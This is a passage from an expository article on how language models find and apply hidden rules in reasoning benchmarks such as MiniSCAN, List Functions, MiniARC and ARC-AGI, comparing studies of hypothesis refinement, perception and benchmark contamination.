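| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 20 points apart with the standard harness but almost the same with the adapters. Anyone ranking the models therefore has to decide first whether note-taking should count.

Systems that run offline have also caught up considerably. The winner of a 2025 preview contest, which had only three hidden games, scored 12.6% by learning which actions were likely to change the picture. The company Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.6%. Frieder's system, which scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard, keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, and does not change its weights during the games. The contest's best-paper prize went to Alexis Fox and colleagues, who gave a model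 a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search the record with code.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize predicted that the best general ideas from such harnesses would end up in commercial products. That prediction has held up better than the one about efficiency, since OpenAI's and Google's own memory-management features now give nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

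## Finding a rule compared with applying it

Qiu and colleagues designed their 2023 study to separate finding a rule from applying it. They tested GPT-4 on ACRE (which objects switch a machine on), MiniSCAN (an invented language taught through 14 examples), MiniARC (small grid puzzles) and List Functions.

List Functions contains 250 hidden rules that turn one list of numbers into another. Joshua Rule created it for a doctoral thesis in 2020. In the 2023 study, each task had eight seen and eight unseen examples. One task included these pairs:

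- [97, 97, 97, 97] → [97, 97, 97]
- [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] → [ ]
- [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] → [76, 17]

One person who saw this task wrote that a number repeated *n* times should appear *n* − 1 times in the output. GPT-4 wrote that the solver should remove the last occurrence of each number and added an unnecessary clause about numbers that appear more than twice. In Rule's own experiment, people who predicted outputs without writing rules averaged 45.9%.

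### The refinement loop

Under hypothesis refinement, GPT-4 writes rules and an interpreter tests them on the seen examples. The procedure has two settings, the number of rules per round (*N*) and the maximum number of rounds (*T*):

1. Show the model the *k* seen examples and ask for *N* rules.
2. Run each rule *h* on the seen inputs and compute its score *s*(*h*).
3. Keep the rule with the highest score.
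4. If that rule gets every seen example right, or if *T* rounds have passed, stop and use it on the unseen examples.
5. Otherwise, show the model its best rule and each example that the rule got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs. Ask for *N* new rules and return to step 2.

The score is the share of seen examples that the rule reproduces:

*s*(*h*) = (1/*k*) × the number of seen pairs (*x*, *y*) for which *I*(*h*)(*x*) = *y*

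Here *I* is the interpreter. A MiniSCAN grammar that reproduces 12 of the 14 examples scores 0.86, and the model then sees the two failures. The interpreter differs between datasets:

| Dataset | What GPT-4 writes | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| ACRE | a label for each object | a short program that checks the labels |
| MiniSCAN | grammar rules with priority numbers | a parser |
| List Functions | a rule in English | Python, after GPT-4 translates the rule into code |
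| MiniARC | a rule in English | Python, after GPT-4 translates the rule into code |

Translating the rules into code did not seem to hurt performance much. GPT-4 completed 65.6% of the List Functions tasks when it wrote its rules directly in Python, compared with 61.2% when its rules were translated. On MiniARC, it completed 13.8% and 14.6% of the tasks, respectively.

### What refinement changed

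With three rounds of five rules, GPT-4's scores in per cent were:

| Dataset | Raw accuracy, direct | Raw accuracy, refinement | Task accuracy, direct | Task accuracy, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 | 82.5 | 28.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 | 18.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 |

Refinement produced by far the largest gain on MiniSCAN. It also raised both scores on ACRE and List Functions, but on MiniARC it cut raw accuracy almost in half and left task accuracy about the same.

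Refinement lost almost nothing on MiniARC except partial successes, which explains this odd result. The 130 tasks have 390 unseen grids, three per task. Under direct prompting, GPT-4 got about 129 grids right and completed 18 tasks, so about 75 of the correct grids came from tasks it did not complete. With refinement, it got about 73 grids right and completed 19 tasks, so only about 16 came from incomplete tasks. A wrong written rule usually fails on all three grids, while a model that answers each grid separately can still get one right by continuing a visible pattern. Qiu and colleagues likewise suggest that some MiniARC tasks depend on pattern matching, which suits direct prompting.

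Only part of the gain elsewhere came from revising rules. When GPT-4 wrote a single rule and could not correct it, it still completed 46% of the MiniSCAN tasks and 45% of the ACRE tasks. Three rounds with one rule per round raised the MiniSCAN figure to 95%, compared with 85% for three rounds with five rules per round. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a larger pool of rules more often contains a grammar that fits the 14 examples but generalises badly. The sampling also differed between the two settings, since GPT-4 gave its most likely answer when it wrote one rule and sampled more randomly when it wrote five.

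Taking a majority vote over five direct answers hardly changed any score, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement. The loop also cost less than direct prompting on MiniSCAN (4.5 cents per task compared with 7.9 cents), because one grammar can be used for all ten unseen commands. On MiniARC, it cost almost six times as much.

Weaker models benefited less consistently. Anthropic's Claude-2 went from solving 6% of the ACRE tasks to solving 55%, but Meta's LLaMA2-70B solved no MiniSCAN task with either method. Some models wrote rules in the wrong format, and long prompts cut off many of LLaMA2-70B's responses. The study's description of language models as "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" therefore fits GPT-4 better than the other models.

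### What independent errors would give

Qiu and colleagues took the gap between raw and task accuracy as a sign of correct answers reached without the rule, but scattered errors alone can also produce one. The table compares GPT-4's task accuracy with what independent errors would give, in per cent:

| Dataset | Direct, expected | Direct, actual | Refinement, expected | Refinement, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
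| ACRE | 0.64⁴ = 17 | 28 | 46 | 59 |
| MiniSCAN | 0.617¹⁰ = 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 85 |
| List Functions | 0.651⁸ = 3 | 40 | 7 | 61 |
| MiniARC | 0.331³ = 4 | 14 | 0.7 | 15 |

MiniSCAN has the widest gap between the two direct scores, but its gap is also the weakest evidence. A model would also complete almost no tasks if it had learned the whole grammar but made random errors on 38% of the commands, or if it handled every short command but failed on the long ones, much as Akyürek and Andreas's network did.

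On List Functions, GPT-4 got every example right in over ten times as many tasks as it would have if its errors were independent. This suggests that it often had the rule, or something close to it, even without writing it down. But the rules vary greatly in difficulty, so correct answers would cluster in the easier tasks to some extent anyway. Under refinement, the clustering is also partly built in, because one rule answers every unseen example in a task.

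To separate a missing rule from a careless use of it, someone has to apply the same written rule in two different ways.

### GPT-4 as its own interpreter

Qiu and colleagues did this by giving GPT-4 the rules it had produced in the refinement experiment and asking it to work out the unseen outputs itself:

| Dataset | Raw accuracy, outside interpreter | Raw accuracy, GPT-4 | Task accuracy, outside interpreter | Task accuracy, GPT-4 |
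|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5 | 77.8 | 59.0 | 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3 | 67.6 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| List Functions | 71.2 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 18.7 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

GPT-4 lost accuracy on every dataset, and on MiniSCAN its task accuracy fell back to zero. GPT-3.5, Claude-2 and LLaMA2-70B also generally did worse than the outside interpreter when they applied their own rules. Qiu and colleagues concluded from these results that the models propose rules without being able to apply them. They call this puzzling because a person who has worked out a rule can normally use it.

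Saying that GPT-4 found rules "without being able to" apply them is too strong. It applied its grammar correctly to about two thirds of the MiniSCAN commands. If its errors were independent, that rate would give only about two fully correct tasks in a hundred, so its score of zero on complete tasks overstates the failure.

GPT-4 also did better with its own written rules than under direct prompting on three of the four datasets. It completed 47% of the tasks instead of 28% on ACRE, and 50% instead of 39.6% on List Functions. Some of this advantage came from the outside interpreter, which had helped to choose and correct the rules, but the improvement still indicates that GPT-4 could make some use of a written rule.

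### The interpreter's share of the success

The parser applied the finished grammar without mistakes and, during the search, identified exactly which examples a draft had failed. When GPT-4 had to apply and judge its own drafts, it got 46.3% of the MiniSCAN commands right, less than under direct prompting, and completed no tasks. The MiniSCAN result therefore depended on the parser. On List Functions, where the rules were easier to carry out, GPT-4 could manage part of the process alone, completing 52% of tasks compared with 39.6% under direct prompting.

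The grammar still came from GPT-4 rather than the parser. The instructions had told GPT-4 what a grammar rule should look like, but a parser cannot invent the rule that "kiki" reverses its two parts. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 also wrote the program that carried out its rule, and the computer only ran it. A person who writes a correct program but makes arithmetic mistakes when working through it by hand still understands the rule.

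The MiniSCAN test also required more than understanding. For a command with three functions, GPT-4 had to split the command in the right place and work out each half before swapping them. It also had to follow the parser's convention that rules with higher priority numbers come first. The standard prompt gave it the rules and the input and asked for the output, without asking it to write out the steps.

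Qiu and colleagues tried to allow for this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, but raw accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from 67.6% to 65.5%, and task accuracy on ACRE fell from 47% to 25%. However, a general instruction to think is weaker than a method for breaking up a command, such as the least-to-most prompting that had nearly solved SCAN's length split with an older model. GPT-4's failure with these prompts therefore does not show that it lacked the ability.

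The format required for rules on ACRE sometimes made a correct rule impossible, because it labels each object separately and cannot record that at least one of two objects is a Blicket. If GPT-4 correctly labels both objects "undetermined", a program that uses only these labels cannot derive the answer "on" for the pair.

The same limitation can mislead the search when the pair is one of the seen examples, with the machine lit. A program that outputs "undetermined" for the pair will count a correct set of labels as a failure and send them back to GPT-4 for revision. GPT-4 can pass the check by labelling one of the objects "on", but it will then give the wrong answer for that object by itself. The 59% task accuracy on ACRE may therefore understate how often GPT-4 had worked out what the evidence showed.

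### Exceptions and wrong examples

GPT-4 usually revised a rule by adding an exception instead of starting again. In one List Functions task, it first proposed removing the number 2 from the list. After seeing where this failed, it proposed removing 6 if the list contained one, and otherwise removing 2. Such changes can raise the score on the seen examples without bringing the model closer to the hidden rule, and further exceptions are unlikely to fix a rule if the original idea was wrong.

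GPT-4's rules for grids also differed from human ones. In one MiniARC task, a yellow shape falls and any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. People described it in roughly those words, while GPT-4 wrote conditions for individual cells and their neighbours. Telling GPT-4 about typical grid changes, such as rotation or copying objects, made some of its rules more readable, but accuracy stayed at 14.6% of tasks.

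To test how well the models coped with errors in the examples, Qiu and colleagues changed one or two numbers in some of the List Functions outputs. The shares of tasks completed, in per cent, were:

| Model and method | No wrong examples | 1 of 8 wrong | 2 of 8 wrong | 4 of 8 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, three rounds of five | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
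| Claude-2, three rounds of five | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-4 also reportedly did substantially worse after a single wrong example when it used the full loop. Warning it that some examples might be wrong reduced the drop in performance but did not eliminate it.

The loop may be partly responsible. If one of eight examples is wrong, the true rule scores 7/8, so the loop continues and prompts the model to revise it. A rule with an exception for the wrong example scores 8/8 and ends the loop. This would fit GPT-4's small loss when it wrote one rule and never revised it, but the table compares different models, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

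Crowdworkers also wrote rules for 50 of the same tasks, with and without one wrong example in eight. Other crowdworkers then compared each human rule with GPT-4's on clarity and fit to the examples. When one example was wrong, the share of GPT-4's rules judged to fit at least as well as the human ones fell by 57.6% in relative terms, while the equivalent share for human rules fell by 38.9%. When the instructions warned of possible errors, the falls were 31.3% for GPT-4 and 33.6% for people.

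Qiu and colleagues conclude that errors generally harmed GPT-4 more than people. This was true for fit without the warning, but with the warning GPT-4 and people did about equally badly. GPT-4 also lost more on clarity than people did in both conditions, though the judges agreed only slightly better than chance about which rules were clear.

### More varied rules, and direct prediction

Wang and colleagues published a method called Hypothesis Search at about the same time, in 2023. It also has a model propose several rules in words, turn them into Python and test them on the seen examples. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to improve performance, while Qiu and colleagues were more interested in what the rules revealed about the models.

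Methods like this waste many of their attempts if the model keeps proposing the same wrong rule. Lee and colleagues measured this repetition in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On List Functions tasks that it failed, only about eight of every 32 programs it proposed behaved differently from one another. Making the model's output more random increased variety up to a point, after which the rules got worse and some programs no longer worked.

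Their solution is called Mixture of Concepts. The model first lists ideas that might be relevant, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting", and then writes one rule for each idea. A model rarely repeats itself within a list, because it can see what it has already written. With eight rules per task, the shares of tasks solved, in per cent, were:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, List Functions | GPT-4o-mini, MiniARC | GPT-4o, List Functions | GPT-4o, MiniARC |
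|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate attempts | 43 | 5.4 | 47 | 9.2 |
| Refinement, two rounds of four | 39 | 5.4 | 52 | 11.5 |
| One rule for each of eight ideas | 49 | 8.5 | 53 | 12.3 |

Refinement helped GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o, refinement and varied ideas differed by only one task on each dataset, so the advantage of variety is clear only for GPT-4o-mini. When the models wrote just one rule, listing an idea first gave no consistent benefit, which suggests that the gain came from variety rather than extra reasoning.

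Lee and colleagues' version of refinement also let the model see the examples again while it translated its rule into Python, which raised the scores significantly. The written rules had evidently left out information that the examples contained. This makes the method better at solving tasks but a less strict test of induction, because the interpreter no longer depends on the rule alone.

Barber and colleagues combine several rules instead of choosing one. GPT-4 proposes six rules for each MiniARC task, and each rule gets a weight equal to its simplicity multiplied by its accuracy on the training cells. A weighted vote then determines the colour of every cell in the output. This keeps several possibilities open when the examples do not determine the rule. But the formula sets the simplicity of the longest rule to zero, so that rule has no effect on the output even if it is the only correct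 one, and no weighting can help if all six rules are wrong.

Some puzzles may be easier to solve without writing a rule. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues trained networks of the same design on the same ARC-like problems, either to write a program or to predict the output grid directly. Programs worked better for exact computation and for combining several ideas, while direct prediction worked better for patterns that are easy to see but hard to define. GPT-4's results on MiniSCAN and MiniARC fit this division well.

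### Whether longer reasoning harms induction

GPT-4 answered without the long chains of reasoning that later models produce. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such reasoning can make models worse at induction, even though it gives them room to propose and reject rules before answering.

The models saw records of play from chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game, and had to state the rules. Some rules were ordinary, but others were invented, such as letting a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 found one invented chess rule 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25% of the time.

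The comparison is uneven because most of the reasoning models were smaller than the models they were compared with. Those from DeepSeek and Alibaba had 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, and xAI's was the "mini" version of Grok 3. Only OpenAI's o3 was full-sized, and it too did worse on the invented rules. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule was correct, including the rules it had stated itself.

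Jin and colleagues examined failed chains of reasoning from the three smaller models. The most common error was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as the suits of cards. Other chains generalised from too few moves or made up rules that the record did not support. When the researchers gave the models a fixed series of steps, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%. With these changes, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones in most games. This suggests that the problem was badly directed reasoning rather than reasoning itself.

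Their mathematical account treats reasoning as a series of corrections to a guess. If *e* is the remaining error, then at step *k*

*e*ₖ = (1 − *γα*) *e*ₖ₋₁ − *γε*

where *γ* is the size of the correction, *α* measures how well the step addresses the remaining error, and *ε* is random noise. A step with negative *α* makes the error larger. Jin and colleagues derive from this that the average squared error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length.

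That conclusion needs a further assumption. If the steps are independent and equal in quality, the average squared error *E* follows *E*ₖ = *rE*ₖ₋₁ + *c*, where *r* and *c* are non-negative constants. Each change in *E* is then *r* times the previous change, so *E* can't fall and then rise. Longer reasoning becomes harmful only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, or if one bad idea affects many steps. The second possibility resembles GPT-4's tendency to add exceptions to a wrong rule.

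### The gap in newer models

Newer models still sometimes fail to apply rules they can state, but the studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show a gap as large as GPT-4's on MiniSCAN. None of these studies exactly repeats the 2023 comparison, in which the model and an outside interpreter applied the same written rule.

The closest results on the same puzzles come from *DiARC* (2026), which lists MiniARC scores of 30.2% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 28.9% for DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models. These are close to GPT-4's raw accuracy of 33.1%, but the task sets seem to differ. The *DiARC* percentages correspond to 45 and 43 of the full 149 tasks, while Qiu and colleagues had removed 19 tasks that relied heavily on matching shapes. The *DiARC* scores also measure only final grids, so they do not separate finding a rule from applying it.

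Models now have little trouble applying simple rules that they are given. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on chains of up to 128 rules, each leading directly to the next. Most of the 16 open models handled the longest chains reliably. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made no errors in its valid trials, and a DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion weights scored 85%. The task is easier than applying a MiniSCAN grammar, because the model never has to decide which of several rules comes first.

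Models can still make mistakes when rules interact. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that had to work out how many "ashen frosts" a fox keeps in a certain garden. The fox starts with seven, but the garden makes it lose three other objects, and it loses two frosts for each of those, which leaves one. The model had all the rules but answered seven because it applied only the first. This is a single illustrative example, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

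*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act on rules they have worked out from examples. In one of its text games, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the colour. The model has to infer these rules from accounts of earlier adventures, then buy the right weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. In other games, the hidden rule concerns an extra step or the order of the steps.

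GPT-5.4-mini did better when it only had to name the answer than when it had to play the game, by about 10 percentage points for rules about objects and 27 for rules about steps. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because naming the answer was marked right or wrong, while the game score also depended on the number of attempts. If a game allows six attempts, a player who succeeds on the second gets only 0.4 points. For rules about steps, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, did better in the games than in naming the answer because it could learn by trying things.

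Some models played the games fairly well but could hardly state the rules. Zheng and colleagues attribute part of this to copying, because a model could succeed by choosing a weapon from the earlier accounts when there were few possible weapons. The seven human participants played and explained better than the best model, but seven people are too few for a firm comparison. Hypothesis refinement gave limited gains, mainly on rules about objects, and did not reliably help with rules about steps.

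ARC tasks allow a more direct comparison between stating a rule precisely and using it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write a rule and produce an output grid for ConceptARC tasks, and graded the rules by hand. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) automated such checks by asking models to write each rule as a Python program. Separately, the models had to predict the usual output grid, judge whether new pairs followed the rule, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

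The models attempted 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 50 new ones called P-ARC. The scores in per cent were:

| Model | Public tasks, output grid | Public tasks, program | New tasks, output grid | New tasks, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 31 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 45 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 64 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 17 | 10 |
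| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 24 | 6 |

Every model predicted a correct grid more often than it wrote a correct program, except Kimi on the public tasks. GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern on MiniSCAN. But the programs faced a harder test, because Beger and colleagues ran each public-task program on around 300 examples, while the model had to predict only one grid. Most of the failed programs ran properly but applied a wrong rule, so poor coding was not the main cause of the failures. Scores may be lower on the new tasks both because those tasks are harder and because the models had already seen the public ones.

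Beger and colleagues also looked at public tasks for which a model had written a program that worked on the original examples. When the model gave a wrong answer elsewhere on the same task, the answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. They take this as evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer will nearly always contradict a correct program, so most of that disagreement follows from how they selected the cases.

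A more informative measure is how often a model made errors despite having a correct program. Based on the published counts, GPT-5.4 did so in 2.8% of its judgements about new pairs, 17.7% of the pairs it invented and 12.5% of its attempts to work backwards. Some of the rejected pairs may have followed the rule but broken the ban on copying an example. These failures are real, but much less severe than GPT-4's on MiniSCAN, where it did not complete a single task with its own grammars.

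These failures may have occurred because GPT-5.4 reached a different rule, rather than because it misapplied a known one. Each question started a new conversation, so the model could not see the program it had written and had to work out the rule again. In two identical runs, it passed all five of the new tests on 185 and 188 tasks, but only 146 of those tasks were the same in both runs.

Beger and colleagues tested how much varying the kind of question mattered on 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially passed. Asking five different kinds of question exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind five times did so in 20.2%. Most of the failures would therefore have appeared without the variation.

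The models in this comparison also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-6 Astra achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. A model that could discover rules but not act on them could not have achieved those scores.

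## What a score can reflect besides rule learning

A score can depend on the harness, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, or on a shortcut, such as translating SCAN commands one phrase at a time. It can also depend on how well the solver perceives the puzzle, whether it has seen similar puzzles before, and whether the examples allow more than one rule. Sometimes a solver reaches the right answer through a rule the designer didn't intend.

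### Seeing the puzzle

A model that misreads the examples looks for a rule in the wrong data. Suppose a shape falls to the bottom row of a grid, but the model places it one row too high when it reads the output. The rule "everything falls to the bottom" doesn't fit the example as the model read it, so the model will reject the correct rule even if it reasons perfectly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the Hypothesis Search team) measured this effect in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* by splitting the work into two stages. In the first stage, a model is prompted to describe each picture in words, looking for things that people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. It sees only one picture at a time, so it can't compare an input with its output and put the rule into the description. In the second stage, a model receives all the pictures with their descriptions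 and solves the task.

The researchers used MiniARC, ACRE and Bongard-LOGO, a test in which the solver sorts new drawings by an idea that some earlier drawings share and others lack. GPT-4o did both stages on MiniARC and Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the solver was a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5. The shares of tasks solved, in per cent, were:

| Test | Solver | Describer | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
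|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.05 | 20.13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 22.0 | 82.5 |

The last row is the best evidence. GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE by itself, 71 points more than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 GPT-4o's descriptions of the images closed 85% of that gap. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the causal reasoning once another model had described the images.

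The row above it, where LLaVA-1.5 used its own descriptions, is much weaker evidence. Each ACRE question has three possible answers, so guessing gets about a third of the questions right. If the percentages count single answers, as the paper's definition of a task suggests, those descriptions only raised LLaVA-1.5 to the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' explanations for 50 tasks from MiniARC and 50 from ACRE. They assigned each wrong answer to the first step that had failed:

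| Test and input | Wrong answers | Misread a seen example | Found a wrong rule | Misread the unseen input | Misapplied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniARC, pictures only | 44 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniARC, with descriptions | 37 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| ACRE, pictures only | 38 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 32 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

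Without descriptions, 39 of the model's 44 errors on MiniARC were misreadings. This count exaggerates the role of perception, because it includes puzzles the model would have failed even if it had read them correctly. With descriptions, misreadings fell by 15, but wrong answers fell by only 7 because reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Correcting a misreading therefore led to a correct answer only about half the time.

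When the same model is used in both stages, a gain could have causes other than better perception, although Wang and colleagues argue that it must come from perception. The descriptions give the model more text before it answers, which may help by itself. A description such as "a red L-shape in the corner" also divides the grid into objects, which can be part of finding the rule. This second effect matters less on ACRE, where a list of the objects and the state of the machine leaves the whole causal problem unsolved.

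Results on text grids also suggest that perception is only part of the difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved at most about one in eight MiniARC tasks even when the grids were written as numbers, so that it could not mistake one colour for another.

An older model had even more trouble with pictures. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on MiniARC. They gave it a separate picture of each grid, showing the cells as either colours or numbers. Its raw accuracy under direct prompting was 1.3% with colours and 12.2% with numbers, compared with 33.1% for GPT-4 reading the same puzzles as text.

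With coloured cells, GPT-4V's raw accuracy rose to 6.0% when it wrote the rules and Python applied them to the exact grids, but was only 0.5% when GPT-4V applied the same rules to the pictures itself. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* likewise found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4V reached human levels of abstraction on ConceptARC.

The gap between text and pictures was still there in the reasoning models of 2025. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, gave three of them all 480 unseen examples in ConceptARC. The scores for a single attempt, in per cent, were:

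| Solver | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
| People | – | 73 |

People scored 91% in Moskvichev and colleagues' study, where they were allowed three attempts. When o3 could run Python, its score on grids shown as pictures rose to 29.2%, because it used image-processing software to read them.

The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. Given pictures and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 192 of the 480 cases but produced the right grid in only 98 of those 192. Its score on pictures therefore understates how often it found the rule.

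The best-known ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores of language models come from text versions of the tasks, so misread pictures cannot explain them. Text can also make a grid harder to read, as the trouble with vertical objects showed, but it still gives the content of each cell.

### Having met the puzzle before

As with SCAN, the web text used to train language models can include ARC's public tasks and discussions of how to solve them. Developers also deliberately train models on such puzzles, and can use programs to generate any number of similar ones.

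In the extreme case, a model memorises the test answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before any fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and answers when neither was in the prompt. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

Keeping test tasks secret protects against memorised answers, but a model may still be familiar with the type of puzzle. Gemini called the number 3 green without being told about colours, which Chollet and colleagues took as a sign that it had already been exposed to this type of puzzle.

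A model may be unable to recall the answer to a task even if the task was in its training data. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes an attempt to train an open model for ARC-AGI-2 on answers alone, using all 1,147 official tasks with known answers, each in 16 versions with the grid rotated or the colours changed. When tested without reasoning, the model failed on all nine inputs the researcher tried, which came from five of these tasks. This was a small test of light fine-tuning, and a large company's training might lead to stronger memorisation.

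Prior exposure to other games can also lower a score. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wasted moves on ARC-AGI-3 because they mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones.

One way to look for familiarity is to change a puzzle's appearance but not its rule. Mitchell's group did this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in ARC's text grids with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&". The scores on the public evaluation tasks, in per cent, were:

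| Benchmark | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2 and 80.8 | 63.2 and 67.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5 and 23.5 | 16.8 and 13.5 |

The average fell by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits.

The drop in score when punctuation marks replace ARC's digits may come from earlier exposure to ARC. But the symbols might also be harder for a model that had never seen ARC, because grids of digits appear in tables and mathematics, while grids of punctuation marks are rare. A fairer test would keep the digits and shuffle the colours they stand for, so that only ARC's colour code changed. GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score with the symbols, so familiarity with the digits explains only a minor part of that score.

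Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open models on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and on 1,600 new tasks of their own. The models averaged 54.4% on the old tasks and 31.2% on the new ones, and they ranked in a similar order on both sets.

They say exposure may have raised scores on the old tasks, but the new tasks may also be harder. In the original counting tasks, for example, the answer is usually a separate bar, while in the new ones it may be a set of stripes laid over the input.

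Some of the low scores clearly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. Mondorf and colleagues also trained VARC, a network with about 18 million weights, only on the new tasks. It had no earlier exposure to ARC, yet ordering and counting were its two worst concepts, as they were for several of the language models. It got 0.1% of the answers right on ordering and 5.3% on counting, compared with 17.6% overall.

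### What pseudowords remove

A pretrained model may already know the words that a benchmark withholds, as Kim, Linzen and Smolensky warned in 2022 and *The Validity of Evaluation Results* confirmed. MiniSCAN addresses this problem by using pseudowords.

Fresh pseudowords hide what each word means but not what kinds of rules to expect. All 100 MiniSCAN tasks use the same grammar, which researchers have published several times. A model trained on descriptions of that grammar could guess that one new word triples a colour and another reverses two parts, and would only have to work out which word does which.

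Lower scores with strange words are also hard to interpret. The model may have been relying on its knowledge of the usual words, or it may just handle strange strings of letters less well.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the variant of MiniSCAN that has pseudowords in its outputs, so that "dax" might produce "zup" instead of RED. The models wrote grammars and a parser applied them. The scores in per cent were:

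| Model and method | Raw accuracy, colour names | Raw accuracy, pseudowords | Task accuracy, colour names | Task accuracy, pseudowords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 77.0 | 72.0 | 46 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, three rounds of five | 29.3 | 19.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude-2, three rounds of five | 41.2 | 41.0 | 13 | 9 |

A solver that treated the outputs as arbitrary labels would score the same in both versions. Every score fell, which suggests that the models did not treat the outputs as entirely arbitrary. The parser makes no mistakes, so the drop must have come from mistakes in writing the grammars.

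But most of the drops are small. With 100 tasks, a change from 46 to 38 could be partly chance, and Claude-2's raw accuracy hardly changed. Knowing the colour words therefore explains little of GPT-4's success. No human score is available for comparison, because people answered with coloured circles.

### When two rules fit the examples

A solver can find a good rule and still fail if the examples allow a second one. Here is a task on a 5-by-5 grid, invented for illustration. Each group of five digits is a row, and 0 is black:

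| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 02220 / 00200 / 00000 / 00000 / 00000 | 00000 / 00000 / 00000 / 00200 / 02220 |
| Seen | 40004 / 04040 / 00000 / 00000 / 00000 | 00000 / 00000 / 00000 / 04040 / 40004 |
| Seen | 00100 / 00100 / 11111 / 00000 / 00000 | 00000 / 00000 / 11111 / 00100 / 00100 |
| Unseen | 33000 / 30000 / 00000 / 00000 / 00000 | ? |

One rule is "flip the grid upside down", which reverses the order of the rows. Another is "rotate the grid by half a turn", which reverses the order of the rows and also the order of the cells within each row. Every row in the seen examples reads the same in both directions, so the two rules give identical outputs. They disagree on the unseen input:

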